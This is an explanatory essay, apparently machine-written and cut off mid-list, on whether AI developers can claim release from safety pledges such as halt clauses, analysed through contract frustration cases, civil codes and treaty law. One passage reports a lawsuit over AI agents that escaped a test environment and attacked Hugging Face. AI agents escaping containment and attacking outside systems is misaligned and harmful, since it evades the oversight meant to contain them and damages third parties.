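# Can an AI developer set aside a safety pledge when the risk it foresaw arrives?

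## Safety pledges, and what it means to be released from one

A safety pledge is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something to limit a risk from its AI systems. Developers of the most capable systems usually collect their pledges on severe risks in one published document, called a safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents, though developers still largely decide what they pledge in them.

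When the time comes to keep a safety pledge, a developer may argue that circumstances have changed. Parties to ordinary contracts have made the same argument in court for more than 150 years. Courts sometimes accept it, but they are reluctant to do so when the parties foresaw the change when they made the contract. Whether that reluctance should extend to safety pledges matters to anyone who must judge a developer's decision to drop a pledge or draft one that will last.

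### The parts of a conditional pledge

Most pledges about severe risks are conditional. Anthropic calls them "if-then commitments". Suppose a developer publishes a pledge that if one of its models can guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, it will have filters that block such help and security that prevents theft of the model. The developer also pledges to stop developing the model until it has both.

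The described level of ability is the capability threshold. The trigger is the event that makes the duty fall due, here a model crossing that threshold. The filters and the security are the required safeguards, and the promise to stop until they exist is a halt clause.

Real frameworks have the same parts in more detail. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development and includes a halt clause.

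The developer normally decides whether the trigger has occurred. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The evidence may also be unclear. Anthropic reports that its preset levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, though a less cautious developer could have argued that its pledge did not yet require them.

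The halt clause covers the case in which the safeguards are not ready. A developer that has promised only safeguards might argue that nobody knows how to build them. That excuse is much weaker if the developer has also promised to stop until they are ready, because the pledge already provides for missing safeguards and stopping is almost always possible.

### Performance, breach, amendment, escape and release

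Five different things can happen to a pledge of this kind, and public argument often runs them together. With the imagined biology pledge they look like this:

- The developer performs the pledge if the filters and the security are in place when the model crosses the threshold, or if it stops development until they are. Anthropic gave a real instance of performance in May 2025, when it activated the safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail.
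- It breaches the pledge if the model crosses the threshold, the safeguards are missing, development continues and nothing excuses the developer.
- It amends the pledge if it changes the terms, whether under an amendment clause (a term that lets it do so) or simply by publishing a new version. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026 and stated that it was doing so before it reached the higher levels.
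- It invokes an escape clause if the pledge itself permits departure on stated conditions and those conditions hold. The imagined pledge has no such clause. It would have one if it ended with the words "unless another company has already released a model with this ability".
- It obtains release if it no longer owes the duty, although it has not performed, has not changed the terms and has no clause to rely on. The ground for release lies outside the text, in what has happened since. A developer with a valid release is not in breach.

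Until a model crosses the threshold, the developer can still amend the pledge. The pledge does not yet require it to do anything, so it has no duty to breach or be excused from.

To rely on an escape clause, a developer must point to the clause and prove that its conditions hold. To rely on an amendment, it must have the power to amend. The date also matters, because a developer that raises the threshold the day after a model crosses the old one has not performed the old pledge. To claim release, it must argue from the circumstances alone, since the text doesn't help it. When a company announces that it is "updating" a pledge because the world has changed, it could be amending the pledge, claiming release from it, or doing some of each. This ambiguity confuses arguments over Anthropic's commitment to pause.

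### Two cases about changed circumstances

English courts trace release for changed circumstances to *Taylor v Caldwell*, which the Queen's Bench decided in 1863. On 27 May 1861 Caldwell agreed to let Taylor use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for concerts and fêtes on four days that summer, at £100 a day. Fire destroyed the hall six days before the first concert. Taylor sued for the money he had spent on advertising and preparations.

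Mr Justice Blackburn began with a rule that favoured Taylor. Someone who makes a positive promise must perform it or pay damages, even if accidents make performance "unexpectedly burthensome or even impossible". He then found an exception for contracts that both parties must have known from the beginning depended on the continued existence of a particular thing. The law reads into these contracts a condition that excuses the parties if the thing is lost. He reasoned that people making such contracts would generally agree to the condition if somebody raised it. These parties "had not present to their minds the possibility of such a disaster", and their agreement contained no term about it. Neither had caused the fire, and the court excused both.

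The Queen's Bench also drew on the French jurist Pothier to limit the exception. A person who owes a specific thing is released from the obligation if it perishes, unless he caused the loss, was already in default, or had agreed to bear that particular risk.

Forty years later, the Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903) extended the principle to a case in which nothing had been destroyed. Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use a flat in Pall Mall on 26 and 27 June 1902, the days planned for Edward VII's coronation processions, and had paid £25 in advance. The King fell ill and the processions did not take place on those days. Henry could still have used the flat, but he refused to pay the remaining £50, and Krell sued him.

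Lord Justice Vaughan Williams asked what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented performance, and whether the event was one that "cannot reasonably be said to have been in the contemplation of the parties". He held that the procession was the foundation, although the contract's two letters never mentioned it, and he decided all three questions for Henry. He contrasted the flat with a cab hired at a high price to go to Epsom on Derby Day. If the race is off, the contract for the drive still stands, because the race was only the hirer's reason for hiring the cab and any other cab would have served. Likewise, a developer may have hoped when it made a pledge that its competitors would follow, but that hope does not by itself make their following the foundation of the pledge.

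Lord Justice Romer agreed with the result "with some doubt". He wondered whether the parties had in fact thought of the risk that the procession might not pass, and whether Henry had accepted that risk. He gave way because his colleagues had found as a fact that the parties had not contemplated it. If they had found otherwise, Henry might well have had to pay.

### The contemplation rule and why pledges strain it

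Romer's doubt rests on what may be called the contemplation rule. Under this rule, a change does not release a promisor who contemplated it when making the promise, meaning that the text or other statements of the time show the promisor had it in mind. Some courts go further and refuse release for any foreseeable change, meaning one that a reasonable person in the promisor's position would have expected, even if the promisor did not.

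The Supreme Court of California took the stricter line in 1959. It said that frustration, the legal term for the kind of release Henry obtained, "is no defense if it was reasonably foreseeable", and that the party seeking to be excused must prove that it was not foreseeable. The reasoning behind both versions is that someone who sees a danger coming can decline to promise, ask for something in return or write in an exception. A person who promises without doing any of these has, on the natural reading, accepted the danger.

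The rule is hard to apply to a safety pledge, which exists only because its author foresaw the danger. Taylor and Caldwell were thinking about concerts, and their bargain did not cover a fire, whereas a developer that pledges safeguards against biological misuse has that danger in mind. Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks "not present at the time the policy is written". OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that AI systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". The arrival of such a capability triggers the pledge, so it can hardly also be a ground for release.

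If the rule stopped there, the developer would lose nearly every case. But a developer seeking release is more likely to cite the conditions around the danger than the danger itself: competitors that have made no similar pledge, a government that has not acted, or safeguards that cost far more than estimated. It may have foreseen some of these clearly, some vaguely and some not at all. The outcome then depends on how specifically one describes what the developer foresaw. "Competition in AI" and "a competitor's release of an unprotected model in the month of our own trigger" can describe the same event, and a developer may have foreseen the first without the second.

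The comparison with the two English cases is strained in two other ways. First, both cases concerned contracts, so the judges could ask what the two parties had jointly assumed, whereas a safety pledge is usually made by one party alone. Second, a halt clause requires a developer to stop, and changed circumstances rarely make stopping impossible. A developer claiming release from one is therefore closer to Henry, who could have paid but saw no point in it, than to Caldwell, who had no hall to offer. Romer's hesitation suggests that a claim like Henry's is harder to win.

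### Two uses of "foreseeable"

When someone seeks release from a promise, having foreseen the change narrows their excuse. In negligence, the law of careless harm, foreseeability instead widens liability, because people are liable for harms that a reasonable person would have foreseen and guarded against.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is an example of the first use. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General adds that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly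 a decade, and that it ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, rather than for negligence. But the state still relies on foreseeability as it would in a negligence case, arguing that OpenAI could see the harm coming and so should answer for it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

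Foresight tends to hurt a developer in both negligence claims and disputes over release, which is probably why people confuse its two uses. In a negligence claim, foresight helps establish that the defendant had a duty at all. In a dispute over release, the promise has already created the duty, and foresight only helps keep it in force. A developer does nothing wrong by foreseeing a change, but it cannot use that change as an excuse for not keeping its promise.

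A developer may also have foreseen one risk but not another. OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks are good evidence that it had considered them, so it would struggle to claim release from a pledge on the ground that such attacks had begun. But those warnings don't show whether it expected, say, a competitor to abandon its own safeguards.

### The questions for a judge of a claimed release

Anyone judging a claim of release, in or out of court, can adapt the questions in *Krell* and add the limits that Blackburn took from Pothier. The order matters because an early answer can end the inquiry.

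1. What did the developer promise, and to whom? The judge reads the version in force when the trigger occurred and checks for an escape clause or a valid amendment. If either one covers the case, the developer does not need release. If the trigger has not occurred, it has as yet no duty to escape.
2. What did the developer foresee? The evidence is the text of the pledge and what the developer said at the time. The judge should compare it with the particular change that the developer now relies on, and not with the danger in general.
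3. Who bore that risk? Foresight is strong evidence that the promisor accepted a risk, but the pledge may allocate it in some other way. A halt clause, for example, appears to place the risk of late safeguards on the developer, which has promised to wait for them.
4. Who brought the change about? Blackburn excused Caldwell for a fire that was nobody's fault. A developer that cites a competitive race has a weaker claim if its own releases set the pace.
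5. What follows? In *Taylor* the whole bargain fell away for both sides. A pledge may need less than that: if a change defeats one safeguard, the developer can still owe the others. Release also leaves earlier duties alone. Vaughan Williams noted that later impossibility does not disturb rights already acquired, and by the same reasoning a developer that was already in breach when circumstances changed remains answerable for that breach.

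## How much foresight counts against release in contract law

Courts that treat foresight as acceptance of a risk rely on an inference in four steps:

1. When the parties made the contract, they could have foreseen the event.
2. Because they could have foreseen it, they could have written a term to deal with it.
3. They wrote no such term.
4. The promisor therefore took the risk, and must perform or pay damages.

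A contract's silence about an event does not alone show which party took the risk, because the person who received the promise could usually have foreseen the event too, and could equally have asked for a term. Courts count the silence against the promisor because of the rule Blackburn started from in *Taylor*, that a positive promise binds unless something qualifies it. The promisor needs the exception and so has to ask for it. This reasoning suits a safety pledge better than it suits most contracts, because the developer writes the whole text and no other party can refuse it an exception.

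### A car dealer's lease in wartime

The standard example is the Supreme Court of California's *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). In August 1941 the owners of a site on Wilshire Boulevard in Beverly Hills leased it for five years to William Murphy, a car dealer. The lease allowed him to sell and service new cars, sell petrol and do very little else. On 1 January 1942, less than a month after the United States entered the war, the federal government ordered dealers to stop selling new cars. It relaxed the order within weeks, but only for military and other high-priority buyers. In March the owners waived the limits on how Murphy could use the site, allowed him to sublet it, and offered to lower the rent if he could not make a profit. He left anyway, and they sued for the unpaid rent.

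Justice Traynor reasoned that if the event was foreseeable, the parties should have provided for it, and their failure to do so "gives rise to the inference that the risk was assumed". He then considered what an experienced dealer would have known in August 1941. For more than a year, the President had held the power to allocate materials and mobilise industry for defence. The car industry was converting to military production, and car sales were soaring because the public expected shortages. Murphy failed to prove, as he had to, that the restrictions were not reasonably foreseeable.

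Publicly known facts were enough for the court, which did not ask what Murphy himself had been thinking. Such facts would probably be enough against a developer too. Anyone who wrote a halt clause in 2023 knew that several companies were competing to build stronger models and that no law required the others to stop.

Murphy also lost on a separate ground. The government had restricted his business without destroying it, he was still selling new cars at another location, and the owners soon found new tenants for the site. He would probably have lost even if no one had foreseen the war. *Lloyd* therefore states the inference clearly but is weaker evidence that the inference changes the outcome of cases.

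### The closure of the Suez Canal

Not all American courts accept the fourth step. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it in *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966). Egypt had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. On 2 October, with the crisis under way, Transatlantic agreed to carry wheat to Iran for the US government. The contract specified where the voyage would start and end, but not the route. The ship left Texas on 27 October, and six days later Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships. The ship had to go round the Cape of Good Hope, which added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. Transatlantic claimed $43,972 on top of the agreed price of $305,842.92, an increase of about 14 per cent.

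Judge Skelly Wright set three requirements for release. An unexpected event must have occurred, neither agreement nor custom can have allocated the risk of it, and it must have made performance commercially impracticable. He assumed both sides had known the canal might become dangerous and thought it arguable that they had bargained over the risk, but he declined to hold that Transatlantic had accepted it. "Foreseeability or even recognition of a risk does not necessarily prove its allocation," he wrote. Parties sometimes cannot agree on a clause to cover a danger they know about, and often they are too busy to write one. They may also have foreseen a different event from the one that occurred. Nationalising the canal, for example, did not necessarily mean that Egypt would block it, even if a confrontation followed.

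Transatlantic's foresight still counted against it. Because it had signed in the middle of a crisis, the court inferred that it was willing to take abnormal risks and judged its extra costs more strictly than those of a carrier taken by surprise. An increase of 14 per cent was not enough. Foreseeability raises the amount of hardship that the promisor must show in Wright's court, whereas in California it ends the claim.

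Wright also quoted a law professor, Edwin Patterson, who thought the word "contemplation" suited "the mental state of philosophers" better than that of business people making a bargain. But many AI developers publish long documents about what might go wrong, so there is often better evidence of what they contemplated than a court would have about a shipping company.

### Foresight as one factor in English law

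English judges reached a similar view in another Suez case, *The Eugenia* (1964). The charterers had hired the ship for a voyage from the Black Sea to India. Both sides' agents knew the canal might close and suggested terms to deal with it, but they could not agree on any and signed without them. The charterers then sent the ship into the canal in breach of a war clause, and the closure trapped it there.

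Lord Denning accepted that the parties had feared this very closure, but he held that the law of frustration could still apply because their contract made no provision for the closure. He rejected the idea that only an unforeseen event can release a promisor. The charterers lost because the ship's being trapped was their own fault, so they could not rely on it, and the closure itself had not changed the voyage enough. From Genoa, where the hire began, the trip would have taken 138 days by the Cape instead of 108 by the canal, and the cargo of iron and steel would not have been harmed.

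Mr Justice Goddard had gone further in *Tatem v. Gamboa* (1939). The Republican side in the Spanish Civil War had hired a ship for 30 days, and a Nationalist vessel seized it after two weeks and kept it for almost two months. Goddard was prepared to assume that the parties had contemplated a seizure, though not such a long one. He still released the Republican side from the contract, and said that "it makes very little difference whether the circumstances are foreseen or not".

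Modern English law falls somewhere between the positions of Goddard and Traynor. The leading judgment is the Court of Appeal's *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd* (2007), known as *The Sea Angel*. In 2003 a tanker ran aground near Karachi and broke in two. Tsavliris, a salvage company, hired the *Sea Angel* for up to 20 days at $13,000 a day to help remove the oil. When the ship had finished, the port authority held it for about 108 days because it wanted security for the cost of the pollution.

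Tsavliris argued that a detention of this kind was unprecedented. It relied on the contract scholar Guenter Treitel, whom it summarized as giving foreseeability little weight unless both the type of event and its extent were foreseeable to a very high degree. Lord Justice Rix thought the argument had become "over-refined". He pointed out that "most events are to a greater or lesser degree foreseeable" and that this alone cannot rule out release. Even an event that the contract expressly mentions may bring it to an end, for example when a strike lasts so long that performance becomes radically different from what the parties agreed.

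Rix therefore weighed foresight alongside other factors, including the contract's terms and context, the nature of the event, what the parties could reasonably expect about future performance, and the demands of justice. He also quoted *Chitty on Contracts*, a standard textbook, which says a court will generally refuse release if the parties actually foresaw the event, though evidence that they intended otherwise can change that. If they could have foreseen the event but did not, the court is less likely to hold it against them. It will do so only if any person of ordinary intelligence would have thought the event likely, or if the parties could reasonably be thought to have foreseen it "as a real possibility".

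Tsavliris lost. Unreasonable detention was a known risk of salvage work, and the industry's standard terms provided for it. Someone who hires a ship by the day ordinarily bears the risk of delay. The company's managing director had thought from the outset that freeing the ship might take three months, and had not regarded such a delay as the end of the contract.

A developer claiming release in England would have to show more than a changed market. McLauchlan (2013) emphasises in *"Frustration" in the Court of Appeal* that the obligation itself must change, and that a change in the surrounding circumstances is not enough. Stopping work on a model is the same act whether or not other companies carry on. The developer might do better with an argument about time. If it wrote a halt clause expecting safeguards within months, and they turned out to need ten years, it could compare itself to a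 shipowner facing a strike with no end in sight. It would then have to explain why its case is stronger than Tsavliris's.

### What the codes ask

Legislators and the drafters of model rules have disagreed on the same question. The United States has two main texts. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Its section 261 borrows from section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions that the states have enacted. Section 2-615 covers sellers of goods. Under both sections, the event must be one whose non-occurrence "was a basic assumption on which the contract was made".

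The drafters' notes differ on how much foresight matters. According to *Revolting Developments* (Wirtz 2012), the Restatement states that an event's being "foreseeable, or even foreseen" does not by itself defeat a claim, while an official comment on section 2-615 refers to an "unforeseen contingency". Many American courts go further and treat foreseeability as a complete bar. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), a federal court in Florida held that section 2-615 does not cover a foreseeable contingency, because the disadvantaged party could have protected itself in the contract. Wirtz notes that scholars have heavily criticised this practice, and he agrees with them.

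Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, applies to a change that was unforeseeable when the parties made the contract and that makes performance excessively costly. The party asking for relief must not have agreed to bear the risk.

Hutchison (2010) recounts in *Fundamental Change of Circumstances in Contract Law* that the framers of the German Civil Code rejected release for changed circumstances, but that war and hyperinflation later made it necessary, and that lawyers based it on the code's duty of good faith. The rule has been in Section 313 of the code since 2002. A court first considers whether the parties would have made a different contract, or none, if they had foreseen the change. It then considers how the contract and the law distribute the risk, and whether it is reasonable to hold the disadvantaged party to the original terms.

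The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts are model rules that bind only parties who adopt them. Article 6.2.2 requires that the disadvantaged party could not reasonably have taken the event into account, that the event was outside the party's control, and that the party had not assumed the risk of it.

| Rule | What a court asks about foresight | Standard | Usual result of a successful claim |
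|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement s. 261 | Did the parties assume that the event would not happen? | What they assumed, with foreseeability as evidence | Release |
| UCC s. 2-615 | The same question, about a sale of goods | What they assumed, though many courts add foreseeability | The seller is not in breach for delay or non-delivery |
| French art. 1195 | Was the change unforeseeable when they made the contract? | Foreseeable | Renegotiation, then revision or termination by a judge |
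| German s. 313 | Would they have agreed to something else if they had foreseen it? | Contemplated | Adaptation, or termination if that fails |
| UNIDROIT art. 6.2.2 | Could the disadvantaged party reasonably have taken it into account? | Foreseeable | Renegotiation, then adaptation or termination by a court |

Under the French and UNIDROIT texts, either foreseeability or acceptance of the risk is enough to defeat a claim for relief. A French judge therefore does not have to infer from foreseeability that a party accepted the risk. A party that expressly took on a risk has no claim even if nobody could have foreseen the event.

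Suppose a developer never considered that a thief might publish a rival's unprotected model, although any security expert would have raised the possibility. By analogy with the French or UNIDROIT rule, the developer's claim for release from a halt clause would fail. Under the German rule, it could still argue that it would have written a different pledge had it foreseen the theft, although the distribution of risk could defeat that argument. In some legal systems, the question of foresight would not arise. According to Hutchison, South African law releases a promisor only when performance has become objectively impossible, and stopping development is rarely impossible.

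### How often foresight decides a case

The available surveys count how often courts grant release but do not record why they refuse it, so they do not directly show how much foresight counts against release. *Frustration of Contractual Purpose* (Weiskopf, 1996) cites two such surveys. A detailed search published in 1953 found no case in which an American court of last resort had expressly followed the doctrine of frustration. A 1960 study found only 29 published decisions, from American courts at any level, that granted relief on that ground. Weiskopf concluded that courts recognise the doctrine in principle but almost never apply it. *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) found that courts rarely excused performance because of pandemic restrictions, and that when they did, they relied on a clause in the contract.

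Weiskopf discusses courts' reasons in one group of cases, where a buyer or seller complains that costs or prices have moved against it. He reports that courts in these cases firmly tend to refuse relief because the party assumed the risk, because the event was foreseeable, or both. Judges often give the two reasons together, so it is hard to tell how much foreseeability matters by itself.

The promisors in *Lloyd*, *Transatlantic*, *The Eugenia* and *The Sea Angel* all lost, although the judges disagreed about how much foresight counts. In each case the court also thought that the change was not serious enough to justify release. Four well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that promisors do not often win release even when a court takes a lenient view of foresight. Foresight would matter more if a halt threatened a developer's survival, because a court could not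 then dismiss the hardship so easily.

### Who can bear the risk more cheaply

Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield gave an economic account of these rules in their 1977 article *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*. They argued that a court should put a risk on the party who can bear it more cheaply, because the parties would probably have agreed to that had they bargained over it. One party may be able to prevent the event for less than the harm it would cause. If neither can, one may be the better insurer because it can more easily estimate the event's likelihood and cost, and can spread the loss. On their account, the promisor is released only if the promisee is better placed to bear the risk.

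The court in *Transatlantic* had reasoned similarly eleven years earlier. It observed that shipowners are best placed to calculate the cost of another route and follow international troubles closely because these affect their trade. Transatlantic could have bought insurance at least as easily as the government.

This account helps explain why foresight matters. The party that sees a danger most clearly can usually prepare for it at the lowest cost. The account also fairly clearly places the risk of late safeguards on the developer, which decides how fast to train its models and how many people to assign to protecting them. Members of the public cannot inspect that work and can hardly insure themselves against a catastrophe.

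On balance, the theory still seems to favour holding a developer to its pledge when the risk is competition, though less firmly than when safeguards are late. The developer could argue that a government could prevent the risk at lower cost, because a government might be able to restrain all the rivals at once and a single developer cannot stop them. But the developer probably knows more about its rivals' plans than the people who rely on its pledge do, and it can budget for a halt.

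It is not clear how much weight the theory deserves. Wirtz says that Posner and Rosenfield's article "has not been influential", while *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* calls the standard economic account "highly influential". They may have different readers in mind, since a theory can influence scholars without changing what judges do. There is also some evidence against the theory. According to Jotwell, a website where law professors review recent scholarship, Uri Benoliel compared a prediction drawn from Posner and Rosenfield with the terms that sophisticated businesses write, and his results helped to disprove it.

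### Nobody can write a term for everything

The obvious objection to the four-step inference is that contracts would be endlessly long if the parties had to deal with every event they could imagine. According to a passage in Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school materials, for every contingency a drafter identifies, "a hundred others will escape detection".

This is a good objection to a rule based on what was merely foreseeable, since almost anything is foreseeable to someone with enough time. It is better to ask, as Wirtz proposes, whether the promisor acted reasonably in disregarding the risk. A remote danger may be foreseeable and still not worth a clause in the contract. The objection has less force against a rule based on what the promisor actually contemplated, because a promisor who has already thought of the event has done the difficult part and needs only to write a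 sentence about it.

*Transatlantic* and *The Eugenia* show that people may leave out even that sentence because they are too busy or cannot agree. Neither explanation helps a developer much. A company that spends months preparing a safety framework and then revises it has time to add an exception, and it has no counterparty to disagree with, although its executives may disagree among themselves. It more likely left the exception out because including it would have made the pledge less convincing. If so, the developer has benefited from appearing firm, and it is fair to hold it to the pledge as written.

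*United States v. Wegematic* (1966) rested on similar reasoning. Wegematic won a government order for a computer it was still developing and had advertised as "truly revolutionary". It missed the deadline and said that unforeseen engineering problems had made the machine impracticable. Judge Friendly refused to release the company from the contract, because otherwise, he wrote, a manufacturer could "gamble on mere probabilities of fulfillment without any risk of liability".

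McCamus's *A Modern Restatement* describes a 1922 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada reached a comparable result. A shipping company had promised to carry lumber to Australia on two vessels that another firm was still building. The vessels were late, and the court held the company to its promise because reasonable people could have contemplated taking the risk of delay. One judge suggested that the result might have been different if a fire had destroyed the vessels. Similarly, a developer that pledges safeguards nobody has yet built takes the ordinary risk that the work will be slow, though perhaps not the risk of an extraordinary accident.

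Records of what the parties discussed can also clarify what a contract's silence about a risk means. In *Glidden v. Hellenic Lines* (1960), another Suez case, both sides knew the canal might close, and the customer had rejected a clause excusing the carrier if it did. The contract allowed other routes, and the court held the carrier to the contract. If a developer's staff proposed an exception for competition and the company published its pledge without one, that history would count heavily against a later claim for release.

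A party also cannot safely rely on a vague general exception. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink could no longer obtain the liability insurance that its lease required. The lease excused failures due to labour disputes, riots, war and "other similar causes" outside a party's control. New York's highest court read those words narrowly and held that the loss of insurance was not similar enough to the listed events.

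### When the promisor causes the change

An event does not release a promisor who caused it, even if it came as a complete surprise. In *Lauritzen A/A v Wijsmuller BV* (1989), Lord Justice Bingham described frustration as the result of an event "over which the parties to the contract have no control". Lawyers call an event within a party's control "self-induced".

The classic case is *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935). Maritime operated five trawlers in eastern Canada, one of which, the *St Cuthbert*, it hired from Ocean Trawlers. All five used a type of net that required a government licence, and both companies knew this when they renewed the hire. Maritime applied for five licences. The minister granted three and asked Maritime to name the boats. Maritime left out the *St Cuthbert*, and then claimed that the hire had ended because the boat could not lawfully fish.

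The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Canada, held Maritime to the contract. The minister had caused the shortage of licences, but Maritime had decided which boats would go unlicensed. Maritime had done nothing wrong in making that choice. A change can be self-induced even if the promisor broke no rule and had sensible reasons.

The Court of Appeal applied this strictly in *Lauritzen*. Wijsmuller had promised to carry a drilling rig from Japan to Rotterdam on one of two special vessels, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It intended to use the second, but that vessel sank after Wijsmuller had committed the first to other customers. The court held that the contract was not frustrated, because Wijsmuller had chosen to use its remaining vessel elsewhere. Although the general law did not release the company, a clause on accidents at sea could still protect it, provided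 that its own negligence had not caused the sinking.

American courts take a similar view. Wirtz describes a 1978 case in which one railway had agreed to pay to use another's passenger terminal in Chicago. When Amtrak, the national passenger company, was created, the paying railway handed its passenger trains over to Amtrak and stopped paying. This was a rational business decision, but the railway had made it freely, so it still owed the rent.

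Now take a developer that trains a model which crosses a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready. It may offer any of the following reasons for release from its halt clause:

- *The model turned out to be more capable than expected.* The developer chose to train the model, and decided how large to make it and when to test it. The pledge did not forbid this, but neither did the law forbid Maritime to choose its boats.
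- *The safeguards are late because there were too few specialists to build them.* If the developer had assigned its specialists to another product, it is in the position of Wijsmuller. A worldwide shortage does not help a company that decided for itself how to use the people it had.
- *A rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards.* The developer did not do this, so the claim survives the test of self-induced change. It must still overcome whatever the developer foresaw and any risk that it accepted.

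The first of these answers is open to some doubt, because developers cannot predict exactly which abilities a training run will produce, and it may seem unfair to say they chose the result. English judges have not settled whether mere carelessness makes a change self-induced, let alone whether bad luck does. But Hall (1984) observes in *Frustration and the question of foresight* that judges have at times linked foreseeability with responsibility, and the link is useful here. A developer that wrote a threshold for biological weapons knew that a future model might cross it. It chose to run that risk by training larger models, even if it did not know which model would cross the threshold.

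The burden of proof could decide a close case. In California the promisor bears it, and under *Lloyd* has no defence if it could have controlled the event. In England the party alleging fault must prove it, as the House of Lords held in *Joseph Constantine v. Imperial Smelting* (1942) after an unexplained explosion on a ship. An outsider would find that difficult, since the developer holds the training records and test results. For a safety pledge the Californian approach seems fairer, because it places the burden on the party that has the evidence.

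The developer may also have partly induced a rival's model release, if the rival was trying to catch up with a comparable model that the developer had already released with weak safeguards. A court would then have to decide how much the developer's conduct had contributed.

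## How the rule works for treaties, state declarations and court decrees

Most of the contracts that shaped the contemplation rule were between two businesses. A safety pledge has no fixed end, addresses the public, and protects people who had no part in writing it. This makes it more like a treaty, a government's public promise about its own conduct, or a court decree that commits a public body to reform. The law on these undertakings does not directly govern a company's pledge, but it offers better models than the law of sales and leases, because judges and drafters had to allow for promises that might last for decades.

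### What Article 62 requires

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969, sets out how states make and end treaties. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), publishes the official British text. Under Article 62, a state that wants to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances must satisfy all of the following conditions:

- *The change affects circumstances that existed when the states concluded the treaty.* A state cannot complain that something it hoped for never happened. Suppose a developer made a pledge in 2023 in the hope that governments would soon regulate its rivals. If they never did, it would fail at this point, because nothing had changed. It would have a better argument if a rival had already made the same pledge and later withdrew it.
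- *The parties did not foresee the change.* The wording concerns what they actually foresaw, and not what a reasonable state would have expected. Since a pledge has only one author, only the developer's own foresight would count.
- *Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.* This resembles the question in *Krell v. Henry* about the foundation of the contract.
- *The change radically transforms the extent of what the state still has to do.* A treaty that has merely become a worse bargain remains binding.

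Even a state that meets these conditions cannot rely on the change if the treaty establishes a boundary, or if the change results from the state's own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation it owes to a party. The exception for breach is narrower than the contract rule on self-induced change, under which Maritime lost the fishing-licence case even though it had broken no rule. By analogy, the exception would not apply to a developer that kept its pledge while training a surprisingly capable model, though the developer might still fail to show that the change was unforeseen. A developer that had skipped the tests its pledge required could not rely on a change that resulted from skipping them.

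A state with a good claim may leave the treaty or only suspend it. Article 65 requires it to notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A developer that dropped a pledge on the day it announced the decision would fall well short of these requirements.

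### The Danube dams

The fullest judicial treatment of Article 62 is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of locks and dams on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest to produce electricity, improve navigation and prevent floods. The main power plant would be at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, and a smaller one at Nagymaros in Hungary. The two states would split the costs and the electricity equally. Articles 15, 19 and 20 obliged them to protect water quality, nature and fishing. The treaty had no clause on termination or withdrawal.

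The project met intense criticism in Hungary. The government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it in October. Czechoslovakia, which had nearly finished Gabčíkovo, prepared a substitute called Variant C that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube and took 80 to 90 per cent of its water. Czechoslovakia then split up, and Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court to settle the dispute.

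Hungary gave five reasons why its notice had ended the treaty. Four of them did not depend on Article 62:

- *Necessity.* Hungary feared lasting damage to the environment, including Budapest's drinking water. The Court replied that necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty but cannot end the treaty, and that the duty revives when the emergency passes. Hungary had not proved an emergency in any case. The dangers were uncertain and mostly distant, and it could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the river water, even if these cost more.
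- *Impossibility.* Hungary argued that a joint investment compatible with the environment could no longer exist. The Court found that Articles 15, 19 and 20 allowed the two states to rebalance economic and ecological needs at any time by negotiation. If joint operation had become impossible, that was originally because Hungary had not done its share of the work.
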